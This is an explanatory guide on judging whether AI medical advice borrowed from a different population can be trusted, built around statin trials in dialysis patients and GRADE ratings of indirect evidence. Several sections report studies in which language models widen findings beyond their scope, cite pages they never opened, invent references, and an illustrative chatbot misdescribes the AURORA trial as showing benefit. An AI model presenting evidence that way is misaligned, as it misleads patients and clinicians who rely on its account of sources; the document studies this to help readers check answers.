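# Judging when AI advice drawn from a similar but different domain can be trusted

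## What borrowed advice is and why it can mislead

Borrowed advice rests on evidence from one group of people or setting and is given to someone in another. A paediatrician who bases a child's dose on trials in adults gives borrowed advice. So does an AI system that answers a question from a rural clinic with results from a university hospital. The *source* is the population or setting the evidence came from, and the *target* is the one the advice is for. Nearly all advice is partly borrowed, since the person asking was not in the trials, and often this does no harm. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, gives the example of a vaccine, where researchers might learn as much from one population as from a sample of all humanity. Borrowing misleads when the source and target differ in a way that changes the answer.

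### Statins in dialysis patients

Statins are among the most tested medicines. They lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. *Impact of renal function on the effects of LDL cholesterol lowering* (Herrington, Emberson and colleagues, 2016) pooled individual records from 28 trials with 183,419 participants. Each fall of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol cut the risk of a first major vascular event (a heart attack, coronary death, a stroke or a procedure to reopen a coronary artery) by 21%. But the major cholesterol trials had excluded patients with advanced kidney disease, according to the review *Statins and Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes in Chronic Kidney Disease*. A doctor who prescribed a statin to someone on dialysis, whose kidneys have failed, was therefore borrowing advice from trials of other patients. Dialysis patients seemed ideal candidates for statins because they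 die of heart disease far more often than other people.

Two trials then tested the borrowed advice. *Atorvastatin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus undergoing hemodialysis* (Wanner, Krane and colleagues, 2005) reported on 4D, in which 1,255 diabetic patients on haemodialysis (filtering of the blood by a machine) took atorvastatin or a placebo. Within four weeks the drug had lowered LDL cholesterol by 42%. Over a median of four years, 226 patients on atorvastatin and 243 on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiac causes. The risk ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.10), so the data are consistent with anything from a 23% reduction in risk to a 10% increase.

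*Rosuvastatin and Cardiovascular Events in Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (Fellström, Bannister and colleagues, 2009) reports much the same result from the larger AURORA trial, which enrolled 2,776 haemodialysis patients. The hazard ratio (a risk ratio that accounts for when events happen) was 0.96, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. Rosuvastatin lowered the patients' LDL cholesterol by 43% from an average of 2.6 mmol/L, a fall of about 1.1 mmol/L. If the general rule had applied to these patients, that fall should have prevented about a fifth of the events, but the largest reduction within the interval is 16%. The comparison is rough because AURORA's main outcome included all vascular deaths and left out artery procedures.

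*The effects of lowering LDL cholesterol with simvastatin plus ezetimibe* (Baigent, Landray and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of SHARP, a trial in which 9,270 people with chronic kidney disease, 3,023 of them on dialysis, took either a placebo or a statin with ezetimibe, a second cholesterol-lowering drug. Major atherosclerotic events, which result from fatty narrowing of the arteries, were 17% less common with the drugs (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.74 to 0.94). The investigators found no good evidence that dialysis patients responded differently from the rest. Their main argument was that 4D and AURORA had missed a real benefit because more than half of the main outcomes in those trials were vascular deaths, which statins do little to prevent unless the cause is coronary. About three-quarters of the main outcomes in SHARP were non-fatal atherosclerotic events.

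SHARP was too small to show whether dialysis patients in particular benefited. Their risk ratio per mmol/L was 0.84, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.13. Herrington and colleagues later combined all three trials, reclassified AURORA's deaths by SHARP's rules and allowed for the smaller fall in cholesterol among dialysis patients. The benefit still shrank as kidney function declined, down to a risk ratio of 0.94 on dialysis (99% interval 0.79 to 1.11). Without the dialysis patients, who made up only 4% of the pooled participants, the trend was no longer significant, so it is unclear whether the benefit fades gradually or drops once dialysis starts. The effect in dialysis patients is probably smaller than in other people, and it may be zero.

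American guidance now treats the groups differently. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) gives statins its strongest class of recommendation for adults aged 40 to 75 with moderate or worse kidney disease and an LDL cholesterol between 1.8 and 4.9 mmol/L. For people on haemodialysis, it says only that continuing a statin "may be reasonable".

### Describing the gap between source and target

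Clinicians divide a treatment question into four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (*PICO*). In the case above, the population is people on haemodialysis, the intervention is a statin, the comparator is a placebo or no drug, and the outcome is heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths. The general statin trials differ from that question in population. SHARP is closer in population but differs in intervention, because of the ezetimibe, and somewhat in outcome. Evidence that differs from the question in any of the four parts is *indirect evidence*, and raters using GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, can mark it down for that.

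A mismatch in outcome is easy to overlook when the evidence concerns a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for what people care about, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease. In 4D and AURORA, LDL cholesterol fell substantially, but heart attacks and deaths did not clearly decrease. If an AI answered that statins "work" in dialysis patients because they lower LDL cholesterol, the evidence would not support reading that answer as a claim that they prevent heart attacks or deaths.

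An *effect modifier* is a characteristic that changes how large a treatment's effect is. Khosrowi (2019) gives a school example in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. If smaller classes raise marks more where teachers are good, then teacher quality is an effect modifier, and a district with weaker teachers should expect a smaller gain. For statins, the likely modifier is the kind of heart disease a patient has. Herrington and colleagues attributed 57% of cardiac deaths to coronary disease among trial participants with good kidney function, but only 27% among those on dialysis. Lowering cholesterol does not prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm or heart failure. Fellström suspected as much when he presented AURORA. MDedge, a medical news outlet, quoted him as blaming calcification and damage to the vessel lining more than cholesterol.

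A study has *internal validity* if the treatment really caused the difference among the people studied. It has *external validity* if the same would hold for other people, settings, versions of the treatment or ways of measuring the result. The general statin trials have excellent internal validity, and their failure to predict the results of 4D and AURORA does not count against it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that writers on the subject mostly list what might go wrong and seldom state the conditions under which a result may apply elsewhere, though they make assumptions about those conditions privately.

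### Confounding and effect modification

People often confuse confounding with effect modification, but the two need different remedies. Confounding is a fault inside a study. Something that accompanies the treatment also influences the outcome, and researchers mistake its effect for the treatment's. They can fix this by studying the same patients with better methods. Effect modification is a real difference between people in how a treatment affects them. It remains however well researchers study the original patients, so they need evidence about different patients.

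Dialysis research has an example of each, and a case in which they are hard to tell apart. Before the trials, Seliger and colleagues had analysed American registry data and found a 32% lower risk of death among dialysis patients on statins (risk ratio 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.86). The data came from the right patients, so nothing needed extrapolating, but doctors had chosen who got the drug. *The lipid story in chronic kidney disease*, a review that covers this work, also describes an international study by Mason and colleagues in which statin users had 23% fewer cardiovascular deaths and 44% fewer deaths from non-cardiac causes. A cholesterol drug has no obvious way of preventing that many non-cardiac deaths. In the pooled randomised trials, statins had almost no effect on non-vascular deaths (risk ratio 0.99). Most likely the doctors had given statins to patients who were already healthier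 or better looked after.

The newest evidence is harder to interpret. *Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes Associated with Statin Use in Dialysis Patients* (Chienwichai, Mongkolrattanakul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 cohorts of dialysis patients who already had atherosclerotic disease. In the ten that reported deaths from any cause, statin users died at a lower rate (hazard ratio 0.85, interval 0.74 to 0.98). The reviewers judged every study to have a moderate risk of confounding. In the largest cohort, for example, 52% of statin users also took beta-blockers, another heart drug, compared with 24% of non-users, and statistical adjustment can only remove recorded differences. Another possible explanation is effect modification, because statins may do more for patients with established arterial disease, and 4D and AURORA did not select for it. The reviewers found no randomised trial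 restricted to such patients, and without one, confounding and effect modification cannot be separated.

### Relative and absolute effects

A treatment's *relative effect* is the ratio by which it changes a risk. Its *absolute effect* is the difference it makes in percentage points. The two are connected by the baseline risk, the risk a person runs without treatment:

absolute reduction = baseline risk × (1 − risk ratio)

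A drug with a risk ratio of 0.8 lowers risk by 20%, but how many people it helps depends on their baseline risk. If the baseline risk is 20%, the drug lowers it to 16% and prevents 4 events per 100 people treated. If the baseline risk is 2%, the drug lowers it to 1.6% and prevents 0.4 events per 100. Suppose the drug also causes a serious side effect in 1 in 100 people, whatever their baseline risk. It then prevents four events for each side effect it causes in the high-risk group, but causes more side effects than it prevents events in the low-risk group. An answer that gives only the 20% reduction is accurate for both groups but leaves out what a patient needs in order to choose.

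The usual practice is to borrow the ratio and apply it to the target's own baseline risk. Herrington and colleagues recommend this for statins. They declined to calculate absolute benefits directly from the trials because the way participants were selected had distorted the baseline risk. SHARP, for instance, excluded people with known coronary disease, so its participants had a lower risk than ordinary patients with equally poor kidney function.

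The practice depends on the ratio staying the same, and in kidney disease it may not. The same researchers estimate that as kidney function declines from mildly reduced to the point where dialysis begins, vascular risk rises about fourfold, while the relative benefit of a statin falls from 24% to 6% per mmol/L, also fourfold. The two changes would cancel, leaving the absolute benefit about the same in both groups. That would support treating dialysis patients, but the argument depends heavily on the 6% estimate, and the interval around it includes zero benefit.

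### How an AI system comes to borrow

Language models learn from text that covers some groups far better than others. Bulbulia notes that the human sciences oversample Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Medicine also has gaps, as the cholesterol trials show. When a user asks about a poorly covered group, the model can answer fluently using what it learned about a well-covered one, and the wording may not reveal the substitution.

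Many systems also search for documents before they answer. The search ranks existing documents by how closely they match the query, so if nobody has studied the target, the top result is the nearest available study. For a question about statins for a patient on peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as the filter, the search will probably return 4D and AURORA, which enrolled only haemodialysis patients. (Of the 7,053 dialysis patients in the pooled analysis, 496 were on peritoneal dialysis.) The citation is genuine, so a user who checks only that the paper exists will be reassured.

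Drug-repurposing systems are designed to match known drugs to new diseases, for example because two diseases involve the same genes or two molecules have similar shapes. The people who use these systems generally know that every match is an extrapolation, but someone using a chatbot may not realize that its advice is borrowed from a different domain.

### The extrapolator's circle

The obvious remedy is to check that the source and target are alike, but this runs into a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in his book *Across the Boundaries*, called the *extrapolator's circle*. According to Trott's account of the argument in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, people extrapolate only when they cannot learn enough by studying the target directly. Yet to show that the source is a good guide, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how causes work in the target, which would make the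 source unnecessary.

Khosrowi reduces the problem to a causal chain. Suppose that in the source, X causes Z and Z causes Y. Ideally, we would confirm both links in the target before concluding that X causes Y there too, but confirming both would already answer the question. For example, statins lower cholesterol, and lower cholesterol prevents heart attacks. A blood test can confirm the first link in a dialysis patient within weeks, but the doctor wanted to know whether the second link holds.

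Adjusting for a known effect modifier does not avoid the circularity either. In Khosrowi's simplest model, the effect of a treatment is b + g × W, where W is the level of the modifier, g is how strongly the modifier changes the effect, and b is the part of the effect that does not depend on W. W is often easy to measure in the target. But g may also differ between the study and the target, and can even change sign. For example, extra tuition might strengthen the effect of schooling in one place and weaken it in another where classmates look down on pupils who need it. The surest way to learn g in the target is to run an experiment there that varies both the treatment and the modifier, and that experiment would measure the treatment's effect directly.

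One way to justify extrapolating from a source to a target is to assume they are alike until somebody shows otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott notes that this rule perversely makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the target, because they can name fewer differences. An AI system that followed the rule would borrow advice most freely for the groups it had the least information about.

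The circle is less of a problem than it looks, because partial knowledge of the target can help a good deal. Steel proposes comparing mechanisms only at the stages where a difference is likely to matter. For example, observation alone could show what dialysis patients die of, without giving any of them a statin, and the small share of coronary deaths was a reason to doubt that statin results from other patients would carry over. Such facts also need care, because they can depend on how deaths are classified. When Herrington and colleagues reclassified the deaths in AURORA, the share due to coronary disease dropped from 32% to 8%.

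It makes sense to start with the information that is easiest to get, which means tracing an AI answer back to its evidence, checking whom the studies enrolled, then listing the mismatches with the target population and rating how serious they are. The next step is to ask whether the same mechanism operates in the target and whether the setting provides what the treatment needs. Where data exist on both populations, causal diagrams can show whether a formula can combine the data into an estimate for the target, and further tests can look for kinds of people the source left out and for differences nobody measured. Regulators have long approved some extrapolations, and researchers have begun to test those that AI systems make. A person can use all this information to estimate how likely the advice is to transfer and decide whether to act on it.

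## Finding out whether an AI answer rests on indirect evidence

Researchers establish a finding for the people they enrolled, the treatments they compared, the outcome they measured and the period they covered. AI answers often leave out some of these limits, and without them readers can't tell how much the source differs from the target. So the first thing to check is the answer's wording.

### How a finding loses its limits

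Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe three ways a summary can widen a finding. It can replace a statement about a specific group with a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It can change the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample reads as a general fact. It can also turn a description of results into a recommendation.

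In one trial of patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, blood clots within 90 days were more common in those given aspirin than in those given enoxaparin, an injected drug that prevents clotting. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarised this as enoxaparin being more effective than aspirin after hip or knee replacement. The summary left out the osteoarthritis, so someone whose mother needs a new hip after a fracture could not tell that the patients in the trial had surgery for a different reason. In another trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. The same model called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That summary kept the population but left out the placebo comparison, the length of the trial and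 the lack of effect on body mass index.

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked each for broad conclusions of these kinds. For 100 medical articles, they also compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Results for summaries of abstracts varied a good deal between models, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

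Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek widened the conclusions of 29% of medical abstracts when asked simply for a summary, and 67% when also asked for accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 14% to 8%.

These figures measure wording, which is only a rough guide to whether evidence is indirect. For example, a DeepSeek summary about weight-loss surgery counted as too broad even though it kept the phrase "in adults with obesity". Peters and Chin-Yee also compared each summary with its original text, without judging whether the original's own conclusions were too broad. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a broad conclusion, which a faithful summary would repeat.

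A generic also means different things to different readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, one of them that statins reduce major cardiovascular events. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which each answered the questions 50 times, rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did.

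A researcher who writes a generic such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may expect colleagues to infer its limits, but a patient is likely to read it more broadly. A model's ratings don't show what it believes, but they are consistent with the finding that models often write generics. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a typical result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses.

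### Whether newer models do the same

Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Two studies of more recent models, both from October 2026, had conflicting results.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for anything that qualified or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (misleading), with 3 or more meaning that it materially overstated the evidence. Depending on the set of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, as did 45% to 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because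 a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Systems repeatedly showed "scope expansion", presenting a result from one experimental set-up as a general conclusion. The scores do not separate this from other kinds of overstatement, such as combining several findings into a claim that nobody has tested, and the printed examples come from machine learning. But the study suggests a likely cause that would apply equally to medicine, which is that some models cite pages they have not opened. The smaller GPT-5.6 model, Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which may well leave out who took part in a study.

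Other recent models have begun to add qualifications that the evidence does not support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. From GPT-5.5 on, OpenAI's models added clearly more unsupported qualifications than the original paragraphs contained. GPT-6 Astra added at least one to almost every paragraph analysing results, while Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none. When asked only for scientific accuracy, Astra still added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. Two doctoral students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers and found that most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader.

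The two sets of results do not form a clear trend, because rewriting a paragraph and summarising a study are different tasks. They do mean that a caution in an AI answer is weak evidence that the model detected a mismatch. A specific caution such as "The trial excluded people over 75" is much more useful than "These results may not apply to everyone", which fits any trial. A reader can check the age limit and compare it with the person in question.

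### Knowing a guideline and applying it to a patient

Faithful wording does not help if the model has chosen the wrong evidence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested for this with Med Evidence Bench, a set of 1,536 questions written by doctors. Ten models, two of them built for medicine, answered 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines and scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1. The wrong options included advice that did not apply to the population in the question, so the models could evidently reject such advice when the correct answer was also listed.

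The models did much worse on 365 real laboratory reports, where the prompt did not state the clinical problem. On average they earned 0.770 of the points for picking out the relevant findings but only 0.165 of those for matching the findings to evidence. The second figure probably understates how well they chose evidence, because a response also had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, and the prompts had not asked for one. The models averaged 0.366 for applying the right rule to the patient, so they sometimes used a rule correctly without citing it. A reader given a rule without a source cannot check which patients it was meant for. All the material was in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues did not test doctors on the same cases, so we don't know what a good human score would be.

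*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight agents, which are models anyone can download, and had them run their own literature searches. Each agent answered 65 questions three times. The questions came from 50 reviews published between July and October 2026 by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. In 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the agent, the wording did not match the certainty of the evidence, and 78% of those mismatched answers were worded too strongly. Usually the agent named an acceptable GRADE level of certainty but then stated the effect without qualification. For example, it wrote that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty and it should have written "may make". Even when the agent had read the review, 18% of answers overstated the result.

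Finding the review mattered far more for the rest of the answer. When the agent had read the relevant review, 2.3% of answers failed, meaning they scored below 0.6 out of 1, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. The difference in scores persisted when Gumus compared answers to the same question, a check that was needed because some questions may have been harder to search for. An AI judge scored the answers against criteria that Gumus had drafted, and no doctor had yet checked the scoring or the criteria.

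Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the review hidden, which is closer to the situation of an agent that has to borrow evidence from a similar domain. Average scores fell to between 0.320 and 0.570, partly because 43 of 160 attempts ended without an answer. In a sample of 17 failed attempts from this condition, the main fault was giving the evidence too little credit in ten and claiming too much in only two.

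The errors were different in a study of real patients in England. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, by asking it to find problems with the medicines of 277 patients from their records. A clinician judged the results. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its review was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 (46.9%). Of the 178 failures, 25 were errors of fact. The other 153 (86%) were failures to take account of context. In 49 of these, the model applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, and in 30 it made a mistake about how British healthcare works.

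One of the patients was a frail woman of 80 with heart failure, coronary disease and kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other standard heart drugs. The model recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought this might suit a younger patient but was wrong for her. The records contained only coded data, so the model had no information about her goals of care. The clinician also saw the model's output while judging each case, which probably raised the rate of agreement.

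### Whether any of these tests isolates indirectness

None of the medical tests isolates whether a model discloses that its evidence is indirect and lowers its confidence. A test that did would ask about groups for whom the best available evidence comes from elsewhere. Peters and Chin-Yee measured grammar. Med Evidence Bench combines choosing the right evidence with naming a source. In EvidenceAgentBench, every question came from a review that answered it, so the agents seldom had reason to use evidence from elsewhere. An AI model classified 60 of its transcripts by their main fault, and in only one was that fault using the wrong population.

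An agent can lose points in EvidenceAgentBench for citing indirect evidence even when it says the evidence is indirect. Among answered attempts, 29 lost points for citing an irrelevant source as support. In 18 of those, according to the judge's explanations, the answer had labelled the source as indirect or as background. Gumus left it to doctors to decide whether a source labelled this way should count against the answer. If it should, developers who tune their agents to the score will discourage the disclosure that readers need.

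The NHS study comes closer, because 79 of its 178 failures involved a general rule that did not fit the patient or the health system. But those 79 include other kinds of mistakes. For instance, the model mistook one woman's two ramipril prescriptions for a duplication, when her doctor had combined two tablet strengths to reach a dose that no single tablet provides.

The closest thing to a direct test is a benchmark built on simulated data, described in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It covers common mistakes in causal reasoning, with a separate category for applying conclusions to other populations and settings. This category was among the weakest for all ten models when they answered directly from the raw data, though their scores improved when they could write code to analyse the data. These results have limited bearing on everyday advice from current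 systems, because the models tested were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and people asking a chatbot for advice rarely give it a dataset. How often current AI systems rely on evidence from a different domain without disclosing it therefore remains unknown, so users have to check each answer.

### Questions that trace an answer to its evidence

A simple way to start is to rewrite the claim in the past tense with its limits restored: among these people, this treatment, compared with that one, changed this outcome by so much over this period. Any part that the answer does not supply is something to ask about. An answer usually contains several claims, and each needs its own source, because a list of references at the end does not show which study supports which sentence. The questions to ask about each claim are these:

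- Which study supports it? Ask for the authors, title and year.
- Whom did the researchers enrol, and whom did they exclude? Age, severity of illness, other conditions and country matter most often.
- What did they compare? The dose may differ from the one in question, and a drug that beat a placebo may be no better than the usual treatment.
- What did they measure, and for how long? This is where a surrogate outcome such as a cholesterol level comes to light.
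- Has anyone studied the target group directly, and is there a more recent review?

The last question matters even when the first source looks sound. One agent in EvidenceAgentBench found a 2020 Cochrane review with a note in its database record that newer reviews now covered the same question. The agent did not look for them and reported low certainty, although the current review had found with high certainty that the treatment made no difference.

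Some subjects need more points of comparison. When Zhao and colleagues checked whether a guideline applied to a laboratory case, they also compared the specimen type, test method, unit, normal range, threshold, country and document version. They did not accept a citation of a guideline as proof that its recommendation applied.

The next step is to open the study. The abstract is often not enough, since it may contain the same broad conclusions as the AI answer. Another reason not to rely on it is that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning conference abstracts after language models arrived (*SciZoom*, 2026), though this may not hold in medicine. The details that matter are usually in the methods section, which lists who could take part, and in the table that describes the participants. If the article is behind a paywall, the trial's public registration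 normally lists the entry criteria.

Giving the model the full text of its sources can also help. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two models the complete documents cited in their reports and had them rewrite the reports, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions was less effective.

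### Why a model's account of its sources needs checking

A model that answers from its training has no record of which document each sentence came from. When someone asks for a source, it composes a reference that fits the claim, and the reference may be real, slightly wrong or invented. According to *HiSciBench* (2025), which tested models on writing literature reviews, invented citations made up 81% of the references from general-purpose models that nobody could verify. (That is a share of the unverifiable references, and a smaller share of the whole.)

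Searching reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In EvidenceAgentBench, only ten answers cited a record that the agent had not retrieved, and in eight of those the agent had miscopied an identification number. Two of the miscopied numbers belonged to real papers on other subjects, so a reader who checked only that the number existed would have missed the error.

A correct citation can still come with a wrong description. The model may have seen only a search extract, as Luna usually had, and answered a question about enrolment with what is typical of such trials. If the product shows which pages the model opened, that record is better evidence of what it read than the model's account. Otherwise the reader has to find the paper and confirm that it contains the number or group the model cited. Until then, it is safest to treat the claim as unsourced.

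### Asking again with a different target

Asking the same question with only the target group changed quickly shows whether the group affected the answer. If the model gives the same figure with the same confidence for a dialysis patient and a person with healthy kidneys, it probably used the same evidence for both. That may be justified, because some effects are the same across groups, but the answer should then include a reason for treating the groups alike.

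An answer can also change without good reasoning. Du and colleagues gave models simulated data on a drink and varied only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash described the drink as beneficial when it was labeled "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was labeled "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Similarly, a word like "frail" could make an answer more cautious without new evidence. A change is informative when the answer cites a study or mechanism that explains it, which the reader can then check.

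Answers also vary by chance. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times on each patient's unchanged record, and only 14% of patients received highly consistent reviews. It is best to ask each version of the question several times, always in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. A difference between groups means little unless it is larger than the differences between repeats.

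### An invented example

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her 68-year-old father, who is on peritoneal dialysis, should start taking a statin. The chatbot replies that statins reduce heart attacks and strokes by about a fifth, and that he stands to gain more than most people because dialysis patients are at high risk. The trial figures below are real.

She asks for the study behind "about a fifth", and the chatbot names the pooled analysis by Herrington and colleagues. She then asks whom the trials enrolled, and it answers that they included more than 180,000 people, some of them on dialysis. This is true, but when she opens the paper she finds that the reduction of a fifth is for all participants together, very few of whom were on dialysis. The paper gives a much smaller figure for the dialysis patients, and too few of them were on peritoneal dialysis to settle the question for her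 father.

She then asks what supports the claim that he would gain more than most. The chatbot cites AURORA and describes it as a trial that showed a benefit in dialysis patients. She opens the paper and finds that the trial is real but the description is wrong. No study supports the claim. The chatbot had combined a high baseline risk with a relative effect taken from other patients.

Finally, she starts new conversations and changes the patient. For a man of 68 with healthy kidneys, the chatbot again gives a reduction of about a fifth, in much the same words. For a man on haemodialysis, it mentions 4D and AURORA and is much less confident. She repeats each version twice and sees the same pattern. The chatbot could produce the relevant trials, but it had not mentioned them in response to her first question.

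She can now state the claim with its limits included, which will be much more useful to her father's kidney specialist than the chatbot's first reply. In the pooled trials, each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol lowered the risk of a first major vascular event by 21% overall and by 6% in dialysis patients. Most of the dialysis patients were on haemodialysis, and the true effect in dialysis patients may be zero.

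## Listing the mismatches and rating them with GRADE

The woman who asked about her father now knows whom the statin trials enrolled, but she still has to decide how much the differences between those people and her father should lower her trust in the result. Listing the differences is not enough, because any two groups differ in countless ways and most of the differences do not change what a treatment does. Raters use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to pick out the differences that matter and record how much they lower confidence in the result.

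### The four levels of certainty

Raters using GRADE assign one of four levels of certainty to the evidence on each outcome. *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review of stroke rehabilitation, reproduces the usual definitions, which amount to this:

- *High*: the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- *Moderate*: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it may be substantially different.
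- *Low*: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- *Very low*: the true effect is probably substantially different.

*A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) describes how raters decide on a level of certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. Five faults can then lower the rating: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, results that disagree, too little data, results missing because they were never published, and indirectness. Each fault lowers the rating by one level, or two if it is severe. Randomised trials whose only fault is some indirectness therefore give moderate certainty.

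Raters judge each outcome separately, so the same trial can be direct evidence about cholesterol and indirect evidence about heart attacks. The rating does not change the estimate. If raters downgrade the evidence for a 20% reduction to low certainty, the summary still gives 20%, and readers have to work out for themselves whether the true figure is more likely to be higher or lower.

### Comparing the question with the study as carried out

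*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current procedure for indirectness. Core GRADE is a pared-down version of GRADE for comparing one treatment with one alternative.

Raters first write down the PICO of the question they want answered, called the target PICO. They then compare it with the study as it was carried out, which may differ from the plan. For example, investigators may have hoped to enroll a mixed group of patients but enrolled only those at low risk, or expected people to keep taking a drug that many stopped. For each difference, raters judge how likely it is that the effect size would be substantially different in the target. The more likely this is, the stronger the case for lowering the rating by one level, or occasionally two.

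The effect in question is normally the relative one, so a different baseline risk is not in itself a reason to lower the rating.

Guyatt and colleagues also indicate how likely a mismatch in each part of the PICO is to lead to rating down. They consider it unlikely for differences in population, somewhat more likely for differences in intervention, and more likely still for comparators when a new drug enters a field that already has an effective treatment. They consider it most likely when the study measured only a surrogate outcome.

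### Ordinary differences and evidence fetched from elsewhere

Population differences receive a low rating because true subgroup effects are uncommon (a later section gives the statistics). Even when reviewers search for direct evidence, the studies they find will differ a little from the target. The patients may be older, come from another country or have more illnesses. Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering the evidence's rating for such ordinary differences. They make exceptions for studies in which many people did not take the treatment, the comparator was poor or the outcome was a surrogate.

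But when reviewers find only weak direct evidence, or none, and deliberately look in another disease or age group, they should expect to consider lowering the rating, because they chose evidence they knew did not match.

Someone reading an AI answer usually can't tell which kind of search produced it. They can instead ask whether a reviewer looking for studies of the target group would have accepted the study the answer relies on. A trial in adults aged 40 to 75 would probably count as direct evidence for a woman of 77, but not for a girl of 7.

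The statin trials show how the advice about ordinary differences can mislead. Guyatt and colleagues list kidney disease among the population differences that seldom justify rating down. A rater who applied this to statins before 4D and AURORA would have rated the certainty too high for dialysis patients. The major trials had excluded these patients, and there was a specific reason to expect a smaller effect in them, since coronary deaths make up only a small share of deaths on dialysis. It is sensible to start by assuming that subgroup effects are rare, but a specific reason to expect one should outweigh that assumption.

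When researchers have data on both groups, they can test whether the effect differs, and raters using GRADE classify any difference as *inconsistency*. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) gives the main signs of a credible subgroup effect: the comparison comes from within trials, a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the researchers named a few suspected differences and their direction in advance. When nearly all the data come from one group, raters classify the concern as *indirectness*. They then have to reason from laboratory findings and similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

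Guyatt and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, declaring that no evidence exists. Panels often do this for children when they could have used trials in adults. The panel for a guideline on pancreatitis in children found very little on antibiotics in that age group, so it searched for adult studies, based its recommendation on those and described the evidence as limited. Other panels use indirect evidence without acknowledging it. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of recommendations that guideline panels had labelled "expert opinion", most of which rested on indirect evidence.

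### Warfarin and heart valves in dialysis patients

People on dialysis who need a new heart valve must choose between a mechanical one and one made from animal tissue. A mechanical valve requires long-term treatment to prevent clots, and that treatment causes bleeding. Reviewers who compared the two valves in dialysis patients found only observational studies, which provided very low-certainty evidence about one of their main bleeding outcomes.

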